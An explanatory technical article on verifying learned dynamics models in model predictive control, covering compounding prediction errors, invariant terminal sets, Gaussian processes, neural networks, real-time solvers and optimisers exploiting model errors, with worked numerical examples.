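# Verifying learned dynamics models before they drive actuators in model predictive control

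## Model predictive control with a learned model, and how model errors reach the actuators

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer predicts how a physical system will respond to different commands, picks the best predicted plan, carries out its first command and then starts again. Engineers use it in robotics, process control, energy systems and autonomous driving. They call the physical system (a chemical works, a building, a drone) the plant, and the devices that act on it (valves, motors, heaters, magnets) the actuators. The predictions come from a dynamics model, a function that predicts the plant's next state from its current state and a proposed command. Engineers traditionally derive this function from physical laws, but increasingly they fit part or all of it to recorded data, which makes it a learned dynamics model. A learned model can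 be wrong about states that its data doesn't cover, and the controller may steer the plant into those states.

### The control loop

At each time step the controller measures the plant's state, then solves an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the version that Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set out is:

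$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i) + V_f(x_N)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0 = x_{\text{now}}\\
& x_{i+1}=\hat f(x_i,u_i)\\
& x_i\in\mathcal X,\quad u_i\in\mathcal U\\
& x_N\in\mathcal X_f
\end{aligned}
$$

- $N$ is the horizon, the number of future steps the controller predicts.
- $x_i$ is the predicted state $i$ steps ahead, and $u_i$ is the input planned for that step.
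- $\ell$ is the cost of a single step, for instance the distance from a target plus the energy used. $V_f$ is an estimate of the cost of everything after the horizon.
- $x_{\text{now}}$ is the state the sensors have just measured.
- $\hat f$ is the dynamics model.
- $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ are the sets of permitted states and inputs.
- $\mathcal X_f$ is the terminal set, a smaller region in which the plan has to end. Its purpose needs an argument, which comes at the end of the section.

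The solver returns $N$ inputs. The controller applies $u_0$, discards the rest, measures the new state and solves the problem again. Sometimes no plan meets every limit, so the solver has none to return. Many practical controllers avoid this by heavily penalizing violations instead of forbidding them. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of constraint: a hard constraint holds at every step, a probabilistic one holds with at least a stated probability, and a soft one only penalizes violations.

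The only quantity in the problem that comes from the plant is $x_{\text{now}}$. The state limits apply to predicted states, so if the model is wrong, the solver can return a plan that satisfies every limit while the plant breaks one.

### Why engineers learn part of the model

A common arrangement keeps what engineers already know and learns the remainder. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the model as

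$$\hat f(x,u) = \hat f_n(x,u) + \hat f_l(x,u),$$

where $\hat f_n$ is the nominal part, which holds the prior knowledge, and $\hat f_l$ is the part that comes from data. If nobody knows anything useful about the plant, $\hat f_n$ is zero and the data have to supply everything.

One reason to learn part of a dynamics model is that some forces are hard to write as equations, such as the force on a drone near the ground from the turbulent air its rotors push. In *Energy-based Regularization for Learning Residual Dynamics in Neural MPC*, Kübel, Krauss and colleagues (2026) kept the rigid-body equations of a drone with tilting rotors and trained a small neural network, on 15 minutes of recorded flight, to predict the acceleration those equations miss. In real flights the mean position error fell from 14.7 to 11.2 centimetres, but when the drone held fixed poses, the controllers with a network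 tracked one horizontal axis worse than the controller that used only the equations. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe a predator-prey model that keeps the growth equations and uses a network for the unknown interactions between species. They prefer this to learning the whole model because models built from data alone can violate physical laws, such as conservation of energy.

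Another reason to learn a model is that a simulator can be too slow for control even when the physics is known. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) wanted to regulate the peak temperature of a steel plate under a moving laser. Their physics solver needs about 103 milliseconds per time step, but the controller must set a new laser power every 0.125 milliseconds. A single five-step prediction would therefore take about 4,000 times as long as the controller has, and an optimiser needs many predictions per command. They trained a neural network on the solver's output and used it as the model in the optimisation problem.

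In *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization*, Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues (2026) use a fast learned model to solve a lightweight version of the control problem, then use the solution as a starting guess for the full problem. An error in the learned model can therefore affect the command only through the starting guess. They tested the method on a simulated pressurised water reactor that follows electricity demand over 24 hours.

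Plants also change, so a model that was once accurate can become outdated. For example, pressure swing adsorption separates gases by trapping one of them in a solid. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) describes how water reduces the amount of carbon dioxide that zeolites can hold, and how impurities such as hydrogen sulphide affect the solid over repeated cycles. However, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* that continuously updating a model can erase what it learned earlier and change the controller unnecessarily. Their method, tested on a simulated district heating system, monitors the controller's performance statistically and adapts only after performance has degraded.

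### A worked example

A very small plant is enough to show how errors grow. Let $x$ be the deviation of a temperature from its target, in degrees, and let $u$ be the heating or cooling that the controller applies in one step. The deviation must stay between −10 and 10, and the input between −2 and 2. The plant follows

$$x' = 1.1x + u,$$

where $x'$ is the deviation one step later. Left alone, the deviation grows by 10% a step, as it might in a tank where a reaction gives off more heat the warmer it gets. The learned model is

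$$x' = 1.05x + u.$$

In the split above, the known part is $x + u$ (the deviation persists, and heating adds to it) and the learned part is $0.05x$. The correct learned part is $0.1x$, so the fit captures half of the effect. The one-step model error is $0.05x$, which is at most half a degree when $x$ is within the limits. From $x = 8$ with $u = 0$, the model and the plant evolve as follows.

| Step | Model | Plant | Gap |
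|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 8.40 | 8.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 8.82 | 9.68 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 9.26 | 10.65 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 9.72 | 11.71 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 10.21 | 12.88 | 2.67 |

With no control action, the model predicts the first constraint violation at step five, but the plant reaches it at step three. A controller with a four-step horizon would therefore accept doing nothing as a plan.

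The gap grows because the model's output at one step is its input at the next. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound. Suppose the model is never off by more than $\epsilon$ in one step, and suppose the plant multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$ per step. (Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant.) Each new step then adds a fresh error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the old gap by at most $L$. After $k$ steps the gap is at most

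$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

In the example, $L = 1.1$, and $\epsilon = 0.5$ bounds the one-step error at every state the model passes through on its way to step five. The sum is about 6.1, so the bound is 3.05 degrees, and the actual gap is 2.67 degrees. As the horizon grows, the sum levels off if $L$ is below 1, because the plant damps differences, but grows exponentially if $L$ is above 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that long predictions on plants with $L$ above 1 amplify small one-step errors very quickly.

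One remedy is to train the model to predict all the steps at once, so that it never takes its own output as input, but this does not always help. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for linear systems in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. The one-step model ends up with lower error as data accumulate if the sensors measure the full state and the model has the right form, but direct multi-step prediction can be considerably more accurate when the sensors measure only part of the state.

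### From a wrong prediction to a wrong command

MPC measures the state and replans after each step instead of carrying out all five. After one step the sensor reads 8.8 where the model predicted 8.4, so the next plan starts from 8.8. Each measurement removes the accumulated gap, but the one-step error remains and can be enough to break a limit.

The simplest controller for the example has a horizon of one step and a cost that counts only the effort of heating or cooling. Its optimal plan is to do nothing until the model predicts a violation, then cool just enough to bring the prediction down to 10. Starting from 8, the controller does nothing for two steps, and the plant goes to 8.8 and then 9.68. The model now predicts 10.16 without cooling, so the controller cools by 0.16, but the plant reaches 10.48 and then settles at about 10.53. The solver reports at every step that the plan meets the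 limit, even while the plant stays about half a degree over it.

Optimisers push plants towards their limits outside the toy problem too, because operation is often cheapest or most productive there. An optimiser can also choose inputs because the model's errors make them look better than they are, which is called model exploitation.

The steel plate shows the same failure on a larger scale. Halilovic and colleagues set a hard upper limit of 800 kelvin on the peak temperature. They trained one version of their network on smooth laser paths, and the temperature never exceeded the limit on paths of those kinds. Then they gave it a path with a sharp reversal, where the laser turns back into metal it has just heated. At the corner the network's prediction was up to 91 kelvin too low, so the optimiser's plan looked acceptable and it did not cut the power in time. The temperature reached 851 kelvin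 and stayed above the limit for 22 control steps. The network predicts its five steps in one pass, so the error came from a situation absent from its training data, not from compounding. The plant in these tests was the physics solver, not real steel.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The model in the example may be wrong because engineers collected the data close to the target. At $x = 1$ the model and the plant differ by 0.05 degrees, which a sensor with a tenth of a degree of noise would hide in any single reading. More measurements, especially far from the target, would move the estimate from 1.05 towards 1.1. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive is called epistemic. If somebody also opens a door at random moments and shifts the temperature by a fraction of a degree, no amount of past data will predict the next opening. This uncertainty comes from noise in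 the plant itself and is called aleatoric. Engineers can use data to measure its size but not to reduce it.

Engineers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data, but for aleatoric uncertainty they can only leave a safety margin or change the plant. In a tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues simulate a car that has to cross unknown terrain under a speed limit, using a model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. One stretch of the terrain initially had no measurements. When they added data from that stretch, the uncertainty shrank, and the car completed the task at lower control cost without breaking the speed limit. The uncertainty estimate can also be wrong. In the same tutorial, a model built on the wrong assumptions about the terrain's shape made biased and overconfident predictions.

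### Three questions about safety

Claims that a learned model is "verified" can be answers to three different questions.

1. Does the learned function have the property that its designers claim for it?
2. Does the learned function match the plant?
3. Does the closed loop, meaning the controller and the plant together, stay within the limits even where the match fails?

In the temperature example, the learned function never predicts a next deviation of more than 12.5 degrees from any permitted state with any permitted input, since $1.05 \times 10 + 2 = 12.5$. This proof is correct, but the plant can still reach a deviation of 13 degrees. The proof covers only the function and uses no measurements of the plant. Proving such a bound for a neural network takes far more work, but the proof has the same scope.

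Checking whether the function matches the plant requires data, and the result depends on where the data come from. This model would get an excellent score in a test near the target, but its error at the edge of the permitted range is ten times as large as at $x = 1$.

Closed-loop behaviour depends on the controller as well as the model. If the same one-step controller, with the same faulty model, plans against a limit of 9.5 instead of 10, the plant climbs towards 10 and never passes it. So a mismatched model can be safe inside one controller and unsafe inside another. A controller with a perfect model can still make the plant violate a constraint.

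### Why meeting the limits now is not enough

Suppose the actuator in the example is weaker, so that the input can be at most 0.5 in either direction, and the controller has the true equation, $x' = 1.1x + u$. Starting from a deviation of 4, the one-step controller does not cool, because the next deviation is still within the limit. The deviation drifts to 4.4, 4.84 and 5.32. Although this is only about halfway to the limit, the controller can no longer stop the rise. Full cooling from 5.32 gives 5.36, and the deviation keeps rising at every step after that, because above 5 the plant adds more than half a degree per step and the actuator can remove at most half a degree.

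Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that some states satisfy every constraint and yet lead unavoidably to a later violation. Safety therefore needs a set of states from which the limits can hold for ever. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. With the weak actuator, the largest such set is the interval from −5 to 5. (With the original limit of 2 the whole range from −10 to 10 qualifies, since full cooling takes the plant from 10 to 9.)

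MPC uses such a set as the terminal set $\mathcal X_f$. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains why for linear systems. Suppose the controller has found a plan of $N$ inputs that ends inside a control-invariant set, and it applies the first input. At the next step, the remaining $N-1$ inputs still lead into the set, and because the set is invariant, one more input exists that keeps the state there. Together they form a valid plan of $N$ inputs, though the solver may find a better one. The same argument works at every later step, so a valid plan exists at each of them, a guarantee called recursive feasibility.

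A small terminal set is easy to find, but it reduces the range of states from which the controller can start. The smallest set is the target itself. In the weak-actuator example, a controller that had to reach the target exactly within a ten-step horizon could start from deviations of up to about 3.1, when 5 is possible. Large invariant sets are difficult to obtain for nonlinear plants, and *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) calls them extremely challenging, if not impossible, to compute. Engineers then use approximate sets and penalize violations of the terminal limit instead of forbidding them. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that this lets the state leave the approximate set, and eventually the permitted region too.

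The guarantee of recursive feasibility, in its basic form, also assumes no disturbance and no model error, which is rarely true of a learned model. The shifted plan is valid only if the plant reaches the state the model predicted. Engineers also compute the invariant set from the model, so model errors can make that set wrong too. For the learned model with the weak actuator, the largest invariant set is the full range from −10 to 10. At a deviation of 8, however, full cooling lowers the deviation to 7.9 in the model but raises it to 8.3 in the plant, and five steps later the plant is past 10.

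*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) compares terminal sets for a vehicle whose dynamics are only partly known. The optimisation problem stayed solvable when the terminal set accounted for every possible value of the unknown parameters. With a terminal set based only on the nominal values, or with no terminal set, the controller on some trajectories reached states from which no valid plan existed.

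## Types of learned model and how they are solved in real time

In the temperature example, the learned part is a single fitted number. Most plants need a more flexible model. It can capture more of the plant's behaviour, but its errors are harder to bound, and the optimiser usually takes longer to compute a command from its predictions.

### Linear regression

Engineers often know which terms belong in the equations but not how large they are. They can then write the learned part as

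$$\hat f_l(x,u)=\Theta\,\phi(x,u),$$

where $\phi$ is a list of functions that they choose, called features (for example $x$, $x^2$ or $x$ times $u$), and $\Theta$ is a matrix of unknown coefficients. The features can be nonlinear, but the coefficients enter linearly, so a formula gives the least-squares fit directly. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of data points.

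In the temperature example the only feature is $x$, and its true coefficient is 0.1. If each reading of the next deviation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, ten readings at $x=1$ give the coefficient a standard error of about 0.03, so an estimate of 0.05 would not be unusual. Ten readings at $x=8$ give a standard error of about 0.004. With a bound of two standard errors, the one-step prediction at the edge of the permitted range could be wrong by 0.6 degrees in the first case and by 0.08 in the second.

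For larger models, statistical theory gives a similar bound on the whole matrix, or an ellipsoid that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability. Because the states and inputs have limits, either one gives a bound on the one-step error. These bounds assume that the chosen features can describe the plant. If the true heating effect depended on $x^3$, a fit with $x$ alone would be wrong however much data it used, and the bound would be too small.

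According to Drgoňa and colleagues, two related methods need less knowledge of the terms. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) starts from a large library of candidate terms and keeps as few as the data allow. Deep Koopman models use a neural network to transform the measurements into new coordinates in which a linear model predicts well.

### Gaussian processes

With a Gaussian process (GP), the engineer chooses no features, only a kernel: a function that sets how closely the unknown effect at one point should resemble the effect at another. A common kernel is

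$$k(z,z')=\lambda\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\eta}\right),$$

where $z$ is a state and input together, $\lambda$ sets the size of the effect and $\eta$ sets how far the resemblance extends. Suppose the data consist of residuals $Y$ (measured next states minus the nominal predictions) at $n$ points $Z$. The predicted residual at a new point is

$$\mu(z)=k(z,Z)\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of data points and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded residuals, and a companion formula gives its variance, which a controller can use to set safety margins.

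Far from all the data, the kernel values are close to zero, so the learned correction fades and leaves only the nominal model. In the temperature example, a GP with data near the target and a kernel width of about a degree would predict almost no self-heating at a deviation of 8. The linear fit captured half of the self-heating there because its one feature extrapolates.

Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, credit GPs with good accuracy from small data sets and little design effort. However, GP error estimates depend on the kernel. The variance measures uncertainty correctly if the plant's residual is the kind of function the kernel describes. Other bounds hold over the whole input range at once without treating the function as random, but they depend on quantities that are usually unknown, such as a measure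 of the function's complexity, so engineers typically set the bound's constant by judgement.

Wang and Zhang (2024), in *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, explain two practical limits. First, preparing an exact GP takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so doubling the data multiplies the work by about eight. To reduce this work, sparse versions replace the data with a smaller set of representative points. Second, the GP's one-step prediction from a known state is Gaussian, but later predictions start from an uncertain state and are generally not Gaussian. Controllers usually keep only the mean and covariance of these predictions and treat them as Gaussian anyway.

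### Neural networks and ensembles

A feedforward neural network alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts the matrices to reduce the prediction error. It needs little prior knowledge but a lot of data. Salzmann, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Real-time Neural MPC*, 2022) trained their network for a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) on 1.8 million data points. Lahr, Näf and colleagues (*L4acados*, 2024) corrected the model of a full-size car with a Gaussian process that used 136 data points. The vehicles and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

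Training a network doesn't bound its error at new points. Engineers can bound its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change. For common activation functions, they can compute a bound by finding the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplying these factors together. Rescaling the matrices during training keeps this bound small. A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since a network that always outputs zero has a constant of zero.

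In a neural differential equation, the network outputs the state's rate of change and a numerical integrator computes the next state. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) cites uses of this method for unknown systems and for extending the physics models of aerial robots. It also describes input-convex networks, whose structure keeps the optimisation problem convex, so any locally best plan is also the best overall.

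An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network predicts a mean and a variance, and disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data. Model-based reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error using a learned model, often uses ensembles because they need no prior knowledge of the dynamics. Schoellig and colleagues caution that reliable uncertainty estimates are still hard to get from neural networks. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as many evaluations as a single network.

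### Physics as a penalty or as structure

Engineers can add a known physical law to a learned model by penalising violations during training, or by writing the model so that it satisfies the law whatever its weights. A penalty only trades violations off against prediction error at the training points, so the trained model can still violate the law, particularly in states unlike those in its data.

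A Koopman model predicts by multiplying its coordinates by a matrix $K$, and its predictions can't grow without limit if $K$ shortens every vector. To get this property, Drgoňa and colleagues write $K=U\Sigma V$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries that a formula keeps below 1, and $U$ and $V$ should be orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Engineers can construct $U$ and $V$ from reflections, which makes them orthogonal whatever the weights are, or leave them free and penalise departures from orthogonality during training. Suppose the largest entry of $\Sigma$ is 0.99. With exact orthogonality, $K$ shortens every vector by at least 1%. If training with the penalty leaves $U$ and $V$ each able to stretch a vector by 1%, $K$ could stretch one by a factor of $0.99\times1.01\times1.01\approx1.01$, so bounded predictions are no longer guaranteed.

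Port-Hamiltonian networks build in a law about energy. They have the form

$$\dot x=(J-R)\,\nabla H(x)+G\,u,\qquad y=G^\top\nabla H(x),$$

where $\dot x$ is the state's rate of change, $H$ is the stored energy, $J$ describes how energy moves between parts of the system, $R$ describes losses, and $G$ describes how the inputs act. The product $y^\top u$ is the power that the inputs supply. Neural networks represent all four functions, but the matrices come from the formulas $J=S-S^\top$ and $R=LL^\top$, where $S$ and $L$ are unrestricted. The energy then changes at the rate

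$$\dot H=\nabla H^\top J\,\nabla H-\nabla H^\top R\,\nabla H+y^\top u\;\le\;y^\top u.$$

The first term is always zero because $J^\top=-J$. The second term subtracts $\|L^\top\nabla H\|^2$, which is never negative. So the model's energy can't rise faster than the inputs supply energy, even in states that are absent from the training data. Engineers call this property passivity.

The passivity guarantee covers the learned energy function, which may differ from the plant's real energy. It holds for the differential equation, so a coarse numerical integrator can break it. Drgoňa and colleagues note that passivity alone doesn't ensure the model has the right equilibrium points.

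Any law built into the model must also be true of the plant. A model with built-in stability couldn't represent the growing deviation in the temperature example, however much data it was trained on.

### Predicting directly from recordings

Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) predicts from recorded trajectories instead of a fitted model. For a linear plant, scaling a possible trajectory or adding two of them gives another possible trajectory. Suppose a recording of the temperature example starts at a deviation of 1. With no input the deviation becomes 1.1, and with an input of 1 it then becomes 2.21. The prediction for a deviation of 8 with an input of −2 is 10.2 times the first step minus twice the second. This combination starts at $10.2\times1-2\times1.1=8$, has an input of −2 and ends at $10.2\times1.1-2\times2.21=6.8$, which matches the true equation.

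A theorem called Willems' fundamental lemma generalises this. If the plant is linear and controllable and the recorded input varied enough, every possible trajectory of a given length is a weighted sum of segments of one recording. Schoellig and colleagues give the required number of samples as

$$N\ge(n_u+1)(L+T+n_x)-1,$$

where $n_u$ and $n_x$ are the numbers of inputs and states, $L$ is the horizon, and $T$ is the number of recent measurements that pin down the current state. For their simulated car on flat ground, with one input, two states, $L=20$ and $T=4$, the formula gives 51. With far fewer samples the optimisation problem had no solution. From 51 samples on, the controller behaved like MPC with the exact model, and extra data didn't improve it.

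This result assumes noise-free data. If the sensor in the small example had read 1.15 instead of 1.1, the prediction would be 7.4 instead of 6.8, because the large weights magnify the reading error. Practical versions therefore penalise large weights and allow some mismatch with the measurements. The simulated car was also tested on bumps with noisy measurements, which breaks the linearity assumption too. The controller then needed more data, and a steady error remained. Error bounds for DeePC depend on the size of the noise. Longer recordings also make the optimisation problem larger, because each segment adds a weight for the solver to choose.

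### What the solver needs from the model

A common way to solve nonlinear MPC problems is sequential quadratic programming (SQP). The solver starts from a guess of all the states and inputs over the horizon. At each step of the guess it replaces the model with a linear approximation,

$$x_{i+1}\approx A_i x_i+B_i u_i+c_i,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the model's derivatives with respect to the state and the input. It solves this simpler problem, uses the solution as the next guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. Salzmann and colleagues use a standard integrator that calls the model four times per step. With a horizon of ten steps, each iteration then needs 40 evaluations of the model and 80 of its derivatives.

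A learned model needs accurate derivatives as well as accurate predictions. Suppose a network has learned $x'=1.1x+0.01\sin(100x)+u$ for the temperature example. Its one-step predictions are always within 0.01 degrees of the true values, but its slope varies between 0.1 and 2.1, while the true slope is 1.1. The model would score very well on a test of prediction error alone, but it would give the solver poor search directions.

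Sampling planners do not use the model's derivatives. They draw many candidate input sequences at random, run the model forward on each, score the results and draw the next batch near the best ones. This method also works for models with abrupt changes, but 1,000 candidates over 20 steps need 20,000 model evaluations per round, or 100,000 with an ensemble of five models. The steps must run in order because each prediction depends on the last, but a graphics processor (GPU) can run the candidates in parallel.

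### What a late command does to a fast plant

Slow optimisation can destabilise a plant even when the model is perfect. In the temperature example, a controller with the true equation can apply $u=-1.1x$ and bring any small deviation to zero in one step. If the computation takes a full step, each command uses the previous measurement and the temperature oscillates with growing amplitude. Starting from a deviation of 1, the successive peaks are 1.10, −1.32, 1.57 and −1.85.

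If the delay is known, the controller can predict the state the plant will be in when its command takes effect, and plan from there. This is harder if the solve time varies between steps, and the controller needs a fallback for steps when the solver misses its deadline. A one-second delay matters little for a slow plant such as a building, but a fast drone can move several metres in that time.

### Real-time Neural MPC

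The direct way to use a network in MPC is to write its matrices into the optimisation software as equations. Salzmann and colleagues found this slow, because the software lacks optimised routines for large networks and runs only on the central processor (CPU). Their framework, Real-time Neural MPC, keeps the network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In each cycle, PyTorch computes the network's outputs and derivatives at every step of the current trajectory guess, in one parallel batch. The solver receives only these values, so the network's size does not affect the optimisation itself.

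The framework also runs a single SQP iteration per control cycle and starts the next cycle from the result, a technique called real-time iteration. The controller does most of the computation before the new measurement arrives, so it then only has to solve the prepared problem and send the command.

The speed test used a ten-step horizon and networks whose weights were set to give zero output, so it measured only computing time. The table gives control rates in hertz on an Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer that a drone can carry, and on a laptop.

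| Layers × neurons per layer | Jetson, direct | Jetson, Neural MPC on GPU | Laptop, direct | Laptop, Neural MPC on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 403 | 109 | 2,228 | 781 |
| 5 × 128 | 6 | 84 | 31 | 598 |
| 12 × 512 | 2 | 61 | 11 | 363 |
| 20 × 512 | under 1 | 46 | under 1 | 232 |

The direct method is faster for very small networks because the framework spends time moving data between programs. For larger networks, the direct method runs far below 50 hertz, the minimum Salzmann and colleagues set for real-time use. In a separate drone simulation on one CPU core, with a network of five layers of 128 neurons, each solve took 179 milliseconds with the direct method and 3.2 milliseconds with the framework. The framework's local approximation did not worsen tracking.

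A real quadrotor then flew a circle at up to 10 metres per second and a figure of eight at up to 14, with the Jetson computing the commands on board. Physics equations alone gave mean position errors of 321 millimetres on the circle and 359 on the figure of eight. Adding a network with three layers of 32 neurons reduced these to 59 and 117. When the direct method was used with the same network, the drone crashed on both tracks because the optimisation took too long. A GP with 20 representative points gave errors of 66 and 260 millimetres, so the network was slightly more accurate on the circle and much more accurate on the figure of eight. But the GP's only input was the drone's velocity, while the network also received the rest of the state and the commands, so the difference may not come from the type of model.

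### L4acados

acados is a widely used solver package for real-time control. It normally computes derivatives from symbolic equations, which most machine-learning models don't provide. Lahr and colleagues wrote L4acados to remove this restriction. It gives acados a problem with the linear dynamics $A_i x_i+B_i u_i+c_i$ and refreshes the three sets of numbers at every iteration from any model that Python can call. They show that the solver then passes through exactly the same guesses as it would with the original nonlinear model, provided it doesn't use the model's second derivatives, as many fast solvers don't.

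One test used a simulated miniature race car that needs a command every 33 milliseconds. With a GP of 400 data points and one SQP iteration per cycle, a solve took 11.9 milliseconds on average, including 2.4 after the new measurement arrived. Iterating until the solution converged took 239 milliseconds, about seven times the length of the cycle. The simulated clock was slowed so that this version could finish, and it completed 20.1 laps against 19.4 for the single iteration. Stopping early reduced the distance by about 3%. A sparse GP, which in theory should need less computation, took 35.5 milliseconds, perhaps because the program moved its representative points at every step and had to redo a matrix factorisation each time.

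The GP version also ran on a 1:24-scale car and on a full-size test vehicle making a double lane change at 30 kilometres per hour. On the full-size vehicle, a notebook computer took 8.2 milliseconds per solve with the GP and 3.1 without it, both within the 20-millisecond cycle. The GP version followed the path more accurately and with less steering effort, but the comparison model had only basic parameter settings, which probably made the improvement look larger.

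### Moving the optimisation offline

Some control cycles are too short for any of these methods. Reiter and colleagues note that for complex problems the solve time may have no upper limit. Engineers can instead solve the MPC problem offline for many states and train a network to reproduce the first command of each solution. The controller then only evaluates the network, which takes nearly the same time in every cycle.

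Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, designed a controller that had to compute a new motor torque every millisecond. MPC with a Gaussian process (GP) model took 116 milliseconds on average and up to 326 on a desktop processor. They solved 1.5 million problems offline and trained a neural network with five layers of 50 neurons on the solutions. On the same processor, the network took 0.24 milliseconds on average and at most 1.64, so it occasionally exceeded the one-millisecond cycle.

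Imitation can fail when the MPC problem has several equally good solutions. If a robot can pass an obstacle as well on the left as on the right, the training data contain both answers, and a network that minimises the squared error learns their average, which steers the robot into the obstacle. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, therefore train the network on the cost and constraint violations that its command would cause, rather than on how far that command is from the recorded one.

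The network also adds an error, the difference between its command and the one MPC would have chosen. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, design the MPC to tolerate command errors up to a size $\epsilon$. The MPC plans against tighter limits, with a margin that grows along the horizon by the same sum as the compounding model error. If the network in the temperature example were wrong by at most 0.1, the margin at the fifth step would be 0.61 degrees. They then use Lipschitz constants and densely spaced training data to prove that the network stays within $\epsilon$. If neither the MPC's command nor the network's output can change much between neighbouring training points, the two can't differ much there. They demonstrated the method on a simulated chemical reactor. The proof assumes the MPC's model is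 exact, so a learned model's own error needs an additional margin.

Benazet and colleagues tested their network statistically. In 97.99% of 35,000 simulated runs, it stayed within 2% of the MPC solution throughout, which implies a true rate of at least 97.1% with 99% confidence. This rate measures agreement with MPC on the learned model, which can still differ from the plant. On the real tool, with the network running at 1,000 hertz, the angle of the wrench's spring at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, probably because of model error. The test lasted 1.5 seconds in total under moderate load, and the hammer stayed within its safety limit with both the network and the older controller. If the limits or the plant change, engineers have to solve the training problems again and retrain the network, whereas an online solver needs only the new limit or the updated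 model.

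## Testing predictions and physical behaviour before the model is used

The usual test of a learned model fits it to part of the recorded data and measures its average one-step error on the rest. Suppose an older controller has kept the temperature in the worked example within one degree of its target. On that controller's data, the one-step predictions of the faulty model $x'=1.05x+u$ are never off by more than 0.05 degrees, which would look excellent. Yet its five-step prediction from a deviation of 1 degree, with no heating or cooling, is off by 0.33 degrees. As the first section showed, the plant drifts past its limit when the one-step controller relies on this model.

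The held-back data can't reveal this, because they come from the same controller as the training data and have the same gaps. *Live in the Moment* (2022) describes a test on fresher data from simulated robots. After every 1,000 steps, the researchers measured the model's error on 1,000 new samples from the current controller.

Even a fair measure of a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a model's one-step prediction score does not always correlate with how well a controller performs with it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, explain that a controller may end up in the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

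### Model exploitation

An optimiser picks the plan with the best prediction, which favours plans whose predictions are too good. Suppose a sampling planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true cost of 10, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 6.8, roughly a third below the true cost, even though the model's errors average zero. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real plans resemble one another, but it grows with the number of plans compared.

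An optimiser that follows the model's derivatives has a more direct route to the same result. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as the true cost minus the optimism, $C_{\text{pred}}(a)=C_{\text{true}}(a)-\epsilon(a)$. The direction in which the optimiser moves the plan is then

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a)=-\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a)+\nabla\epsilon(a).$$

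The first term improves the plan. The second makes the model more wrong about it, in the favourable direction.

Researchers used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze to test whether a model's predictions become too optimistic as a planner refines its actions. The model predicts how camera images will change, and the planner makes up to 90 adjustments to its actions to bring the predicted image closer to a goal. The researchers carried out the plans from 720 saved simulator states and compared the real distance from the goal with the predicted one. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments, but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

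In a second experiment, they carried out eight candidate plans from each of 300 states. For action sequences copied from the training data, the average optimism was 1.9, and the model picked the best of the eight 27% of the time. For plans produced by the optimiser, the same model's optimism was 17.4, and it picked the best plan 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. Testing the model on recorded actions would therefore have made it look much more accurate than it was on the optimiser's plans.

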